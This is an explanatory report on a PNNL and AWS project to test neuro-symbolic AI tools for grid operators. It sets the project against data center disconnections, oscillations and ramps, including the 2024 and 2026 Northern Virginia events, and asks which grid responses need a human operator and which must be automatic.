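# The PNNL and AWS test of neuro-symbolic AI for grid operators facing data center loads

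## What PNNL and AWS announced, and how a grid control room works

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is a US Department of Energy laboratory in Richland, Washington, that has long researched the electric grid. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business. PNNL (2026) announced in a news release on 27 July that it and AWS would develop and evaluate AI tools for grid operators. A grid operator is a person in a control room who keeps electricity supply and demand balanced and equipment within its limits. An organisation that does this work is called a system operator. The tools include AWS's neuro-symbolic AI. This kind of AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit rules, logic or equations.

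PNNL's grid experts will develop and evaluate the systems with AWS. They will run scenarios in the laboratory's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center (EIOC), whose two control rooms mirror real grid operations. The work will use what PNNL describes as a secure "hybrid-cloud Amazon environment", which splits computing between an organisation's own machines and a cloud company's. The stated aims are to improve situational awareness (operators' grasp of what is happening on the grid and what may happen next), reduce the burden on operators, make the grid more resilient, and help it adapt to faster and more variable supply and demand. PNNL says it will "explore and validate" tools that "could help" operators, and neither organisation has announced that any of them will be used in a working control room.

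PNNL's examples of what AWS's neuro-symbolic tools might do are choosing where to shut off power during wildfires, keeping power flowing in a hurricane, and protecting the grid from a cyber or physical attack. PNNL brings up data centers later, as a reason control rooms need help, so the project it announced is not quite a test of AI against data center loads. Some data centers need as much electricity as a small city, and their demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. Todd Hay, a data and software engineering researcher at PNNL, concludes that people cannot work at that speed and that control rooms therefore need "automated tools and decision-support, including AI systems". But Hay also describes tools that sort incoming data so that a person can make an informed decision, and a person cannot do that within tens of milliseconds. PNNL has not specified whether AWS's tools would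 respond to data center loads automatically or advise operators.

A good deal else is missing. PNNL names no AWS product and gives no budget, timetable, measure of success or result. Nor does it name a utility or system operator as a partner, or say whether any of the scenarios will contain a data center event. The Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business' *PNNL, Amazon look at AI to solve grid challenges* (2026) repeats the release and adds only that Amazon is itself launching power-hungry data centers. Neither organisation appears to have published anything further by 6 December 2026, under "AI" or under "SI", for "super intelligence", the term that federal pages have used for AI since 29 September. (The National Laboratory of the Rockies, or NLR, a sister laboratory, now writes of "generative SI for grid modeling".)

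Two other AWS projects could be confused with the PNNL test. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon Web Services Partner to Connect AI Data Centers* announced a separate partnership in the same month to connect data centers to the grid faster. And in slides from June, Amazon Web Services (2026) presented an "Agentic AI based Co-Operator for Grid Control Room". Its software takes in live grid data, weather, forecasts and operating manuals, runs thousands of simulated studies, and shows the operator risks, consequences and options, with a human "in the lead" for the decision. The design resembles what PNNL describes and may well indicate what AWS could bring to Richland, but nothing public connects the two.

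### Keeping supply and demand in balance

A grid's wires store no useful amount of energy, so generators must always produce as much power as customers are using. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, explains the consequences in *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021). North America has four large grids, or interconnections: Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec. Each behaves like one huge machine in which all the generators turn in step. The machine's speed is its frequency, normally 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds. Frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and drops when supply falls short.

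NERC compares this to a town's water system. The pumps represent generators, the water customers draw represents electricity demand, and the level in the storage tanks represents frequency. The level has to stay within very tight limits, and when someone opens a large tap, it drops quickly for everybody until the pumps catch up.

When a large generator fails, the remaining generators slow slightly and release some of their rotational energy, which delays the fall in frequency. Many electric motors also help by using less power at the lower frequency. Then governors, which are speed controls on the generators, increase the power supplied to the grid. These automatic responses stop the fall and partly restore the frequency. Slower controls and operators' decisions then bring it back to 60 hertz.

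Responsibility for that last stage lies with balancing authorities, organisations that each match supply to demand within one area. Texas and Quebec have one apiece, and the Eastern and Western grids have many. Above them, reliability coordinators watch over the health of a wider region. In a grid with several balancing authorities, operators at each one follow a number in megawatts, the area control error. Leaving out some corrections, it is

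area control error = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) + b × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where b, in megawatts per hertz, expresses the area's share of the common duty to support frequency. Take an area that has arranged to import 100 megawatts while its meters show 130 coming in. The first term is −30: the area is leaning on its neighbours for 30 megawatts it did not arrange. If frequency also stands at 59.98 hertz and b is 500, the second term adds another −10, and the error is −40 megawatts. Operators correct it by raising generation, by buying power, or sometimes by reducing demand.

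A region can match supply to demand and still overload a line, because every line and transformer has a limit and power spreads over the network according to physical law, regardless of the route the buyer and seller intended. Operators therefore also have to stay within these limits after the loss of any one line, generator or other element, a requirement engineers call N-1 security.

Protection devices act faster than any of this. A relay measures conditions such as current, voltage or frequency at one point. When a reading crosses a set limit, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open, often within a few cycles, to isolate a fault (a short circuit, for instance where a tree touches a line) before it destroys equipment. Customers' equipment has its own protection. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026), equipment disconnects unnecessarily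 when it lacks ride-through, the ability to stay connected through a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. Voltage and frequency then stray further, protection disconnects more loads and generators, and the disturbance can cascade. PNNL argues in the July release that the grid's protection systems cannot withstand the nearly instantaneous changes that concentrated data center loads produce.

### What operators see and do

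Operators monitor the grid through an energy management system, which NERC defines as an automatic control system that helps them maintain situational awareness and lets them control devices remotely. These systems can fail. NERC analysed 521 events involving them that companies had reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019.

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a 2021 report for PNNL by Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, lists fourteen systems and tools that control rooms depend on. The three central ones work in sequence. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) collects readings from equipment and sends commands back to it. A state estimator uses the readings to estimate load and generation at every location, including places where a meter has failed. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to simulate losing one element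 at a time, and warns the operator of any loss that would push the rest of the grid beyond its limits. Alongside these, automatic generation control adjusts power plants to maintain frequency and the agreed power exchanges with neighbouring grids, and alarm programs report changes and abnormal conditions.

Much of the work is therefore about events that have not happened. According to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024), NERC's standards require transmission operators and reliability coordinators to assess the grid's reliability every 30 minutes, with tools such as contingency analysis. An operator who learns that losing a certain line would overload its neighbour can shift generation or switch equipment while both lines are still in service.

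The tasks range from routine dispatch of power plants to restoring a grid after a collapse. Cassiadoro and colleagues find several difficulties in them that bear on PNNL's stated aims. Tasks come at the same time with different deadlines, and some have to wait for others. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. The tools are poorly connected, so staff read each output separately and combine the information in their heads. They typically judge risk without a dedicated tool. Operators must also be ready for some emergencies so rare that they may never face one in their careers.

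All this makes a reasonable case for software that sorts and connects information, but it does not show that operators would welcome it. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that control room staff have traditionally hesitated to accept new tools. Their conditions for a new tool are demanding for a language model: the tool must be accurate, give a clear message, be available around the clock, and let the user take manual control when it malfunctions. They base these conditions on decades of their own control room experience and on industry trends, not on experiments.

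### From grid sensors to language models

"Situational awareness" is an established term in grid operations, and PNNL has a history of helping to provide it. Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, power failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of load in an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada*. Parts of the United States had no power for two days. According to the Department of Energy's *Synchrophasor Technologies for a Better Grid* (2016), the cascade began with line failures in northern Ohio. Investigators found that the causes included poor tree trimming, inadequate operator training and computer failures, and that operators lacked situational awareness.

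The Department responded by spreading the use of a better sensor, the phasor measurement unit. It records electrical conditions 30 to 120 times a second and time-stamps each measurement so engineers can line up readings from places hundreds of miles apart. PNNL managed an early project of this kind in the eastern grid. Its project lead, Matt Donnelly, said in American City & County's *Blackout Prevention Effort Launched This Summer* that the system might have helped operators take steps to avoid the blackout had it existed a year earlier. The Department makes a similar claim in its case study. Both claims are guesses by people with a stake in the sensors, but they are not implausible given what the investigators found.

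In 2007 the work became the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative. Before a round of federal grants, the country had only about 250 of the devices, many of them research grade. The grants supported ten projects that were to add about 850 more by 2013. The projects involved 57 utilities and grid operators and had a total budget above $300 million. PNNL says it led the effort. The initiative, since renamed Novel Applications for Synchronized Power Instrumentation (NASPI), describes itself as a group of volunteers from industry, universities, laboratories and government, funded by the Department of Energy and supported by PNNL and the Electric Power Research Institute.

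Phasor measurement units usually report 30 times a second, according to NASPI. That is about 100 times faster than conventional SCADA, which implies one SCADA reading roughly every three seconds. A 30-millisecond change in a data center's demand will normally begin and end between two SCADA readings. A phasor measurement unit will record at most one point during the change at the usual rate, and three or four at the highest rate. Whether operators can see such an event therefore depends partly on their instruments, because an AI tool cannot recover detail that no sensor recorded.

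Alison Silverstein, then NASPI's project manager, said in the Department of Energy's case study that the industry had good software for displaying the measurements but still had to learn how to use them to operate the grid better. To address this, PNNL turned to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reported that its researchers were working to increase confidence in such methods for grid operations while keeping human expertise "in the loop".

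Language models opened another line of work. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and that can use this ability to answer questions, summarise documents and write instructions for other software. Chen and Anderson (2025), in *Connecting Minds*, a PNNL report, explain the attraction for power engineers. Earlier AI for the grid worked on structured numbers, whereas a language model can work with written documents and call on programs that do the calculations. They propose twenty uses, five in each of four groups: power system operations, asset management, system planning and analytics, and energy management and protection systems. For each they describe the motivation, the approach, sample inputs and outputs, and the expected benefits. (PNNL's publication page carries the date 6 August 2025, though its news releases place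 the report in May.)

The obvious objection is that a language model can hallucinate, presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. PNNL's July release attributes this to the way the models learn, by predicting likely words, and adds that they do not actually "know" what a word means. That last claim is philosophically contested, but the practical worry does not depend on it. An operator under pressure may be unable to tell when a fluent answer is wrong. NLR slides from June 2026 give the engineers' version of the objection, that the grid "follows the physical laws, not probabilistic outcomes". The slides also mention the problem of extreme cases that were not in any AI's training data.

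Neuro-symbolic AI is meant to reduce the danger by adding knowledge and reasoning that do not come from word prediction. SiliconANGLE's *AWS leads the charge in neuro-symbolic AI for smarter, safer intelligence* (2025) describes the approach as a blend of data-driven learning and symbolic logic, and reports that AWS is investing in it. PNNL explains that for the grid, the added knowledge means understanding physics. Logic and physics can catch different errors in, for example, advice to close a breaker and return a line to service. A written procedure may forbid this while a crew is working on the line, and a logical check can catch the violation if it has the rule and the facts. Finding out whether closing the breaker will overload another line requires a power flow calculation, which works out how much power each line carries. PNNL writes that a useful tool would have to be "trained with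 knowledge" of how electricity flows. A model with that training alone could still err, but a separate calculation could test its advice. AWS and PNNL may intend to use logical checks, training, separate calculations, or a combination.

### EVE@PNNL and the Genesis Mission

The AWS partnership is part of a larger programme. In May PNNL (2026) launched Enhanced Visibility and Event Response, or EVE@PNNL, to develop real-time AI analysis, realistic simulations and new sensing and monitoring tools for the grid. Bruce Walker, a PNNL advisor, named two main challenges, hostile states and the country's "lack of visibility into the underlying physics in the system". AI might help operators decide where to send electricity, which parts of the grid to isolate and what kind of generation to use. Walker also wants EVE@PNNL to serve as a test bed, where operators can try new tools without real-world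 consequences and utilities can gain confidence in using AI in the control room. His aim is partly to encourage adoption, but a fair trial must allow for the possibility that a tool is not good enough.

The programme leans towards security. PNNL says on its project page that EVE@PNNL will specifically target cyber intrusions, physical attacks and the manipulation of communications. It will begin in the EIOC and later extend to a National Security Research Center now under construction on the Richland campus. Its planned partners include federal agencies and the owners of electric infrastructure critical to defence. This helps explain why the examples for AWS's tools include attacks but not data centers.

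EVE@PNNL also goes further towards automation than the AWS announcement. Its plans include "autonomous reconfiguration" of the grid and controlled islanding, in which a section separates from the main grid and runs by itself. In July, Hay spoke instead of augmenting human oversight without overwhelming operators with information. One programme can pursue both, but evidence that a tool gives operators good advice would not show that it can safely switch equipment on its own.

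PNNL places both EVE@PNNL and the AWS work under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In February, PNNL (2026) described the mission as an effort by all 17 national laboratories to connect supercomputers, AI systems, scientific instruments and their data. One of its projects is a national AI platform for grid operators. NLR leads the project, Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories are co-leads, and PNNL is a core technical contributor among six further laboratories. They plan to train the model on grid control data, records of past adverse events and stress tests, then have operators test how well it supports planning, forecasting and decisions. Marcelo Elizondo, a technical lead for PNNL's team, gave the example of reviewing market data, where operators can have as little as three hours to make important decisions. That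 is a short time for a person with much to read, but ample time for a language model to draft an answer and other software to check it. They could not do this during an event lasting tens of milliseconds.

PNNL received more Genesis funding just before the AWS announcement. On 22 July PNNL (2026) reported that it would lead 16 projects in the first round of awards and contribute to 26 others. One of the 16 will use AI to improve decisions in power system planning and operation. A day later, PNNL's *The Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center Marks 20 Years of Advancing Grid Innovation* (2026) described talks among several laboratories about a shared national test bed for control room technology, including AI. PNNL says the AWS partnership supports the Genesis Mission, but it has not said whether any of these awards funds the partnership or whether AWS's tools will be part of the national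 platform.

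## What data center loads do to the grid

PNNL has described the fast changes in data center demand only in outline. They take three forms, and a tool that handles one well could be useless for another. When a fault on the grid makes the voltage dip, a data center may disconnect and switch to backup power. The other two forms come from software inside the building. Demand may swing up and down every few seconds while the data center trains an AI model, and it may rise or fall steeply when a job starts or stops.

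For a long time, grid operators could ignore what any one customer was doing. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Barrier to Bridge* that the demands of millions of customers rise and fall at different moments, so the total is smooth. Even in a heat wave, when a whole city runs its air conditioning, the compressors switch on and off at different times. AI training doesn't vary in this way, because one job keeps tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) working in sync. Data centers also disconnect from the grid at the same time. Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in a personal capacity in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, attributes this to companies copying the same designs from campus to campus, so that many sites react to a dip in the same way.

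### Sudden disconnection

A data center protects its computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which store energy in batteries or flywheels and take over at once when the grid's voltage falls. If the problem lasts, backup generators start within seconds, according to *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The computers keep running, but they stop drawing power from the grid.

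NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that how long a data center stays off the grid depends on its equipment. Battery systems usually return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine typically carry the load until staff switch it back by hand. Some sites also count voltage dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, run on backup power until someone reconnects them.

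At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers opened within a few cycles, as they should. They then closed again automatically to test whether the fault had cleared, which is normal practice because many faults on overhead lines are brief. The breakers at each end of the line made three attempts, mostly at different times, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

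About 1,500 megawatts of load dropped off the grid, all of it at data centers. NERC found that the customers' own protection and controls had disconnected all of this load, not the utility's equipment. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC does not say how many sites were involved.

Operators had not anticipated the loss. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage climbed to 7 percent above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise nearby voltage. NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. It was concerned that engineers had always planned the grid to survive the sudden loss of large generators, but not of so much load at once.

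A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, five days before PNNL announced its work with AWS. It also began in Northern Virginia, where the utility is Dominion Energy. Dominion and PJM Interconnection, the system operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, presented preliminary findings two weeks after the event. According to Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a conductor pulled free of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line at 7:56 a.m., apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Protection again worked as designed, and the breakers again tried to reclose. The first 2,970 megawatts of data center load left the grid 24 seconds after the line first opened, and another 1,099 megawatts left 67 seconds later.

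PJM and Dominion say the first wave caused the second, because losing so much load raised the voltage and the high voltage caused more sites to transfer. This is plausible, but the line's last failed reclosing came only ten seconds before the second wave and might have contributed. The two waves add up to more than the total of about 3,800 megawatts that both organisations give, possibly because some load returned between them.

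PJM's area control error went from −246 to +3,928 megawatts in a minute, and frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM reports that operators reduced generation and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes. Some capacitor banks tripped automatically on high voltage, and operators took further steps to lower it. Customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes. The lost load equaled about 59 percent of the combined maximum demand of the two data center clusters where the loss happened.

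PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said that the data centers were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. Savalia, writing about the 2024 event, disagrees with that diagnosis. In Savalia's view the breakers that reclose the line and the counters inside the data centers each did what their designers intended, but nobody had coordinated the two. For 2024 the evidence favours Savalia, since most of the load left on a count of three. For 2026 PJM and Dominion have not published enough about individual sites to tell. (NERC and PJM each sent federal regulators proposals on such loads in November, as Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports.)

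*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents, lists four disconnections in Northern Virginia between July 2024 and June 2025, ranging from about 540 to 1,800 megawatts, but PJM puts the largest, on 17 February 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts. Ireland's system operator, EirGrid, has reported losing up to 52 percent of its connected data center load. The Texas system operator has analysed 32 events of at least 100 megawatts since January 2023, but 28 involved cryptocurrency mines and none involved a traditional data center. Mines may use different protection from AI sites, so the Texas record is a doubtful guide to how AI sites will behave.

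A data center's past response to voltage dips can be a poor guide to its next one. Cheerla describes a site that shed about a fifth of its load when voltage fell to 72 percent of normal for 67 milliseconds. In another event, the same site shed its entire load, although voltage fell only to 75 percent, for 75 milliseconds. Another site went through four dips without reducing its load, because its controls counted them differently. Some owners have since changed their settings, for example to ignore short or shallow dips. A tool that learned from the events of 2024 could be wrong about the same sites today, and an operator cannot see the settings from the control room.

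### How far frequency and voltage move

When load disappears, the surplus power speeds up the generators' rotors, and frequency rises at a rate of

df/dt = ΔP × f0 / (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the change in frequency in hertz per second, ΔP is the lost load in megawatts, and f0 is the normal frequency, 60 hertz. S is the combined rating of the running generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of electrical equipment capacity that can be treated as megawatts here. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning rotors could supply that full rating, so the rotors hold H × S megawatt-seconds of energy. The formula contains a 2 because this energy grows with the square of the rotors' speed, so raising the speed by 1 percent takes about 2 percent more energy.

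Suppose a grid loses 1,500 megawatts of load and H is 4 seconds. If S is 400,000 MVA, or 400 GVA, frequency rises at 1,500 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 400,000), or about 0.03 hertz per second. On a 20 GVA system it rises at 0.56 hertz per second, twenty times as fast. After half a second, frequency has risen by little more than a hundredth of a hertz on the large system and by more than a quarter of a hertz on the small one. These figures are illustrative and apply only to the first moments, before governors respond. Measurements also show the effect of size. Cheerla gives about 0.26 hertz per second for Ireland's small system, whereas the loss of 3,800 megawatts in Virginia moved frequency in the much larger Eastern grid by less than a tenth of a hertz in total.

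On a large system, local voltage can be a worse problem than frequency. Every generator in an interconnection helps absorb a surplus, and Mark Henry, chief engineer at the Texas Reliability Entity, notes in *Large Load Risk* that the July 2026 frequency spike was visible across the whole Eastern grid. Voltage has to be controlled locally. Heavily loaded lines lower it, so utilities install capacitor banks near big customers to hold it up. When those customers suddenly disconnect, the capacitors keep raising the voltage until they are switched off. In 2024, frequency peaked less than 0.1 percent above normal, while voltage peaked 7 percent above. In 2026, if PJM and Dominion are right about the second wave, high voltage disconnected another 1,099 megawatts even though frequency was never in serious trouble that day.

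N-1 security does not by itself cover such an event. In both July events, the grid lost one line, which it could operate without. The trouble came when dozens or hundreds of devices on customers' premises reacted to the same voltage dip, and a contingency analysis that removes only the line will not show that reaction.

### Repeated swings

AI training runs in repeated rounds. In each round, the GPUs compute at close to full power, then drop to near idle while they exchange results. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements on large working clusters of Nvidia H100 chips in which power demand swung at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), demand can also fluctuate 5 to 30 times a second during the high-power part of the cycle.

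The clearest evidence from the grid itself comes from Dominion, whose phasor measurement units recorded swings for a year at about 0.40 hertz, or one every two and a half seconds. According to Cheerla, engineers first took these swings for a stability problem and only later recognised the rhythm of computing work. Conventional SCADA readings would have been misleading, because a reading every three seconds is too slow to capture the swing and would instead show a false, gentle cycle of about 15 seconds.

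The size of the swings is harder to establish. Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues (2025) write in *MegaWatt Mayhem*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that some AI work can change a site's load by as much as 90 percent in seconds. Chen and colleagues describe changes of hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Both works are reviews of other people's research, and their figures are better read as changes a big site could cause than as changes grid instruments regularly record.

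Even a modest swing in demand can matter if it is badly timed. Groups of generators in distant regions naturally sway against each other at roughly 0.1 to 1 hertz, and training rounds that last one to ten seconds repeat at the same frequencies. A load that rises and falls in time with the sway can amplify it. These swings can continue for as long as the training job runs, whereas a disconnection is over in moments, even if its effects last for hours. One utility, Southern Company, already limits such variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz to 10 megawatts per site, a small fraction of a large data center's demand.

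Some oscillations near data centers come from power equipment rather than from the rhythm of computing. Dominion also recorded one at 14.7 to 14.8 hertz that lasted about two hours, and the facility's owner confirmed that the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies had caused it. Rescheduling a training job would presumably not have stopped it. An operator, or a tool advising one, therefore has to identify the source before suggesting a remedy. The instruments may not allow this, because a phasor measurement unit that reports 30 times a second can only just register an oscillation of nearly 15 hertz and cannot properly register anything faster.

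### Fast ramps

Demand also changes steeply when thousands of chips start a job, pause to save their progress or recover from an error. Bashir and colleagues give rates of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. A single GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the change over one or two grid cycles. Cheerla puts the fastest ramp for a whole facility at roughly 50 milliseconds, which agrees with PNNL's "tens of milliseconds". Demand may then stay at the new level for as long as the job runs, so generators have to follow it.

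The evidence for ramps is weaker than their prominence suggests. Bashir and colleagues cite the July 2024 event as the first case of the problem that regulators documented, but the load dropped that evening because protective equipment reacted to a fault, not because jobs started or stopped. Starting training jobs gradually, as a system operator could ask a company to do, would have kept none of the 1,500 megawatts on the grid.

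Not every AI site will behave like one large training job. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) scaled measurements of individual servers up to a simulated facility. At 80 percent utilisation, the facility's load often levelled off at its maximum, which was steadier for the grid but meant worse service for customers. Mixing different kinds of work also smooths total power demand, but *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) found that short ramps persist.

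The best-documented ramp occurs when load returns after a disconnection. If the data centers that disconnected in July 2026 had returned at an even pace over the full 30 minutes, PJM would have needed about 127 more megawatts each minute. They could have returned much faster. After the 2024 event, NERC warned that this kind of uncontrolled reconnection could cause further problems, although it did not in that case.

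### PNNL's load profiles

In a PNNL study, *Reliable Integration of AI Data Centers at Scale*, Nandanoori, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the power consumption of research computers using two open datasets. One came from the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the other from SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities. They concentrated on the MIT data and calculated characteristics of the cluster's power use that could help system operators plan generation. They also built what they call a "rudimentary" model to generate synthetic load profiles, which are artificial records of demand over time.

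In a related PNNL paper, *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads*, Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola (2025) fed MIT Supercloud records into a simulated grid with 16 generators. Some records contain abrupt spikes, typical of short bursts of inference (running a trained model to answer requests). Others step up to a noisy plateau, as happens when training starts, and one oscillates persistently by nearly 20 percent from peak to trough.

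They also generated inference loads artificially. At each time step the program decides at random, according to an average arrival rate, whether a new job has arrived. It assigns the job to an idle server, which then draws full power for a random length of time. Adding up the servers gives the computing load. Cooling follows with a delay:

new cooling power = old cooling power + α2 × (α1 × computing power − old cooling power)

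where α1 is the share of computing power that cooling eventually needs, 0.15 in their example, and α2 sets how quickly it gets there. If computing power jumps from 100 to 200 megawatts, the cooling target goes from 15 to 30. With α2 at 0.1, cooling rises to 16.5 megawatts in the next step and approaches 30 gradually. The resulting profiles climb like a staircase as jobs accumulate.

The weak point is scaling up measurements from a research cluster to a large site. Suppose a site is modeled as 100 blocks of computers, each of which swings by 1 megawatt. The site swings by 100 megawatts if all the blocks move together, but typically by only about 10 if they move independently, because independent variations partly cancel and their total grows as the square root of their number. A research cluster runs many people's unrelated jobs, while a commercial training site may run a single job on every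 chip. The same measurements can therefore yield a harmless load or an alarming one, depending on an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. The algorithm that Kwon and colleagues print appears to simulate one rack of servers and multiply the result by the number of racks, which assumes that all the racks move together.

The MIT data are also old by AI standards. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* dates from 2021, and one of the jobs researchers have since studied in it involves BERT, a language model from 2018. PNNL's Crawford, Hunyh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Center Duty Cycle Development*, note that a rack of AI servers now draws 600 kilowatts or more, up from 5 to 40 before the AI boom. Better substitutes are hard to find. *Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) uses artificial loads because no real-time measurements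 of AI data centers at the transmission level are public. AWS presumably has measurements from its own data centers, but neither it nor PNNL has said the project will use them.

Even perfect records of computing work could not reproduce a disconnection, the kind of event in which the grid has actually lost thousands of megawatts of load. The records can supply swings and ramps, but they contain no voltage dips, dip counters or backup generators. To simulate a disconnection, engineers need models of the electrical equipment. PNNL published a library of these in January, described in *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling of Large Data Centers for Grid-Level Studies* (2026), but the models are generic and do not represent particular sites. Cheerla looked for a model of a specific data center that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance it had not been tuned on, and found none.

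## Deciding which responses need an operator and which must be automatic

Engineers cannot yet reliably predict how a particular data center will react to a disturbance, and much therefore depends on how the grid can respond after the load changes. These responses take anywhere from milliseconds to hours. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) distinguishes primary control, the immediate local response of governors, motors and other devices, from secondary control, in which a balancing authority restores the balance centrally, by computer or by hand. Secondary control normally takes minutes, though hydroelectric plants can often respond faster, according to the NERC definition in ps-wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025). Secondary control also depends on recent data, and NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* requires balancing authorities to collect the readings for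 their area control error at least every six seconds.

The table adds the faster and slower responses and matches them with the three kinds of load change. The times are typical, and they overlap.

| Response | Usual time | Who or what acts | What it can do about data center loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection devices | Milliseconds | Relays and circuit breakers; data centers' own protection | Isolates the fault. The data centers' own protection may then disconnect the load |
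| Generators' automatic response | Seconds | Governors | Limits the change in frequency after a disconnection or a fast ramp |
| Central balancing signals | Seconds to minutes | The balancing authority's computer | Adjusts generation when a ramp leaves demand at a new level, but is too slow to follow each swing |
| Operator instructions | Minutes | Grid operators | Restores balance and voltage after a disconnection, manages the return of load, traces swings that persist |
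| Planning | Hours and longer | Engineers and operations planners | Sets reserves, limits and equipment settings for disconnections, swings and ramps |

A 50-millisecond ramp ends before the control room receives its next reading, and before a language model can write advice, a logical check can approve it and an operator can read it. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes load losses and oscillations that occur in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

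But the trouble often lasts much longer than the change that started it. Dominion's oscillation, for example, lasted two hours, which was enough time to look for the source and telephone its owner. According to PJM (2026), its operators restored the balance in nine minutes in July 2026, well within the 30 minutes that NERC's standard allows.

An adviser to the operator can therefore help before and after a fast change. Beforehand, it could look for faults that would disconnect many sites at once and suggest holding more generation ready to reduce output. Afterwards, it could group hundreds of alarms under a probable cause, explain what seems to have happened and propose next steps.

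The July 2026 event also included a 67-second interval that suits neither protection devices nor people. If high voltage did cause the second wave of disconnections, lowering the voltage sooner might have prevented it. But an operator would have had only those 67 seconds to notice the first loss, understand it, read a recommendation and switch off capacitors. An automatic control could easily have switched them off in that time if engineers had worked out its settings in advance. Some capacitor banks did trip automatically that morning, but engineers would need to study whether they could have tripped earlier without causing low voltage in other events. An AI tool could help with that study outside live operations, when engineers have time to check the answer.

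### Who decides in PNNL's plans

Hay says that people are too slow for data centers, and also that a person should make the informed decision. Both can be true only if they refer to different decisions. People are too slow to act in the first seconds, so they must decide in the minutes afterwards or during preparation. Hay blurs this distinction in PNNL's July release by asking for both automated tools and decision support "to handle those dynamics".

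PNNL's example uses for AWS's tools involve slower decisions. For instance, weather forecasts usually give operators some warning before a wildfire shutoff. This suggests that the tools would advise operators, and that any protection against fast changes would have to come from something else.

The plans for EVE@PNNL include "AI-informed" controls and protection schemes that would respond when they detect an anomaly, for example through autonomous reconfiguration or controlled islanding. This wording could describe two different designs. In one, an AI system decides during the disturbance which breakers to open. In the other, AI helps engineers devise a scheme beforehand, people approve it, and conventional relays carry it out when the conditions arise. Grids already work in the second way when frequency falls dangerously low. Engineers make an informed decision months ahead about how much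 load to disconnect at each frequency, and relays then disconnect it automatically.

The second design fits Hay's remarks more easily and is easier to test, because engineers can simulate a fixed scheme against thousands of events before relying on it. Its weakness is that the grid may reach a state nobody planned for. A system that could decide on the spot would be most valuable in that situation, but also hardest to trust.

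Islanding needs care where there are many data centers, because the separated section has less inertia than the full grid. If an island the size of the earlier 20 GVA example lost 1,500 megawatts of load and its governors did not respond, its frequency would rise by more than one hertz in two seconds, about twelve times the total rise in July 2026. Islanding to contain an attack could therefore leave the separated section more vulnerable to the next voltage dip.

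### Changing the loads instead

It may be better to change how data centers behave than to advise operators on how to respond to them. If data centers stayed connected through brief voltage dips, changed their demand gradually and reduced it on request, control rooms would have far fewer emergencies. PJM's Bernabeu compared the problem to an earlier one with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also used to disconnect them during minor disturbances. PJM reports that it and its stakeholders approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, wants requirements for data centers "in place before the load comes on the system".

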